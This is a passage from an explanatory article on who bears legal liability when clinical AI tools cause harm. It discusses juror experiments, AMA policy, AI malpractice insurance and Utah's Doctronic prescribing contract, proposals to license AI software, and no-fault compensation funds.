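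The experiments can't show how often real doctors would lose in court. Participants heard no opposing experts, did not deliberate with other jurors, and gave ratings rather than verdicts. All the stories concerned one cancer drug and ended in harm. Results from radiology suggest that the type of error also matters. According to AJMC, jurors may blame a radiologist more for disagreeing with AI that correctly found a bleed or a cancer, and be more forgiving if the AI has produced false alarms or missed abnormalities.

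### Making the vendor pay and protecting the clinician

In a March 2026 survey by the American Medical Association, physicians ranked clear liability rules highest among the regulatory actions that would build their trust in AI. A policy its delegates adopted in November would hold the vendor, manufacturer or distributor liable if a defective product causes harm even though the physician used it as intended and with sound judgement. If a hospital or insurer requires the tool, that organisation would share liability with the vendor, according to Loading Dose AI.

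This would be fairer to a doctor who could not have detected a fault, such as a badly chosen objective. It would settle less in the case of the mistyped weight. The software multiplied correctly, so the patient would have to argue that a product without a weight check is defective. The maker would reply that a doctor who confirmed 72 units for an 80 kg man did not exercise sound judgement. The court would again have to decide whether she should have noticed the error.

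The association's October framework would divide accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm, Kallur reports. In the case of the mistyped weight, the hospital's staff made the error, the maker could have added a check, and the doctor had the final say. Many US states already let juries split fault by percentage, so all three could pay part of the damages.

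The November policy calls for legal protection for physicians. This could mean that rejecting AI advice is not in itself evidence of negligence, which would offset the bias found in the juror experiments. Broader protection would be hard to defend because it could cover a doctor who rejected a correct standard dose and gave five times as much.

### Insurance and the Utah contract

An AI company can also take on liability and insure against it. Marketplace reports that Doctronic, whose software renews prescriptions in Utah, says it has a first-of-its-kind AI malpractice policy. In *AI Prescribing Has Entered the Chat*, the physician Saag writes that the policy holds the software to the same standard as a physician, and asks how an insurer can price the risk of an algorithm.

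Software is difficult to insure because it can repeat one mistake many times. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 doctors, each with a 1% chance a year of a $500,000 claim. It expects about ten claims a year, costing $5 million, and will rarely see more than 20. If it instead covers one program with a 1% chance a year of a fault that injures 1,000 patients, the average cost is still $5 million, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and owes $500 million in a bad one. A policy with a $10 million limit would leave most of those patients uncompensated unless the software company could pay the rest.

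Insurance also helps patients only if the company is legally responsible for the harm. According to TechTarget and Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, Mello criticises the Utah agreement for leaving Doctronic's accountability unclear and notes that the company's terms of service disclaim liability for harm from its products. US courts often refuse to enforce such waivers in medical care, but an injured patient might have to go to court to find out whether this one is enforceable.

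The state protected itself better, with a contract that requires Doctronic to compensate Utah for any liability costs the state incurs, according to The ASCO Post's *Could AI Be Licensed to Practice Oncology*. The contract also relieves the company of duties to create and keep medical records and make them available to patients. That could weaken a patient's case, because she may need a record of the software's questions and her answers to prove that it made a mistake. A state that wants company insurance to replace a doctor's liability should require the company to keep those records and accept responsibility in its terms of service.

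### A licence for the software

In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026), Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, criticises Utah's approach and argues for licensing AI much as states license doctors. He reasons that AI tools increasingly work like clinicians, so medicine needs a common standard for deciding when they are ready to practise. Licensing served that purpose in the nineteenth century, when doctors' training varied widely.

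Bressman and his co-authors propose a new federal digital licensing board to oversee the system, according to Penn LDI, the university's health-economics institute. The FDA would still assess products before sale, selected health systems would help introduce them, and state medical boards could handle continuing oversight and discipline. Makers would not have to apply to 50 separate states. Slides from the State of Utah list a similar model, with a monitored "digital residency", among several that officials could use.

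The American Medical Association opposes giving AI a licence. Its objection is partly sound on liability, because software has no assets to pay damages. A board could solve this by licensing a named company and requiring it to carry insurance. Suspending the licence would then stop a faulty dosing program in every hospital at once, which no malpractice verdict can do. The licence would have to apply to only one version of the software, just as a pilot's results do.

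The federal government has not chosen among these proposals. In its November roadmap for clinical AI, it devotes two sentences to liability and predicts that clearer pathways will "naturally lead to clearer ownership of liability", according to Loading Dose AI. Bettelheim (2026) notes in *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* that paying for more automation could make it harder to determine who is liable.

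Price and colleagues raised a more radical possibility in 2019, in a passage that the blog post *Now Here Is An Issue It Will Take A While To Get* (2019) reproduces. Legislatures could create a no-fault fund, like the US scheme for vaccine injuries. A patient who received 72 units instead of 32 could claim compensation without proving whether the typist, the doctor or the maker was to blame. Hospitals and makers would still need to pay into the fund according to the harm they cause, or they would have less reason to prevent wrong doses.
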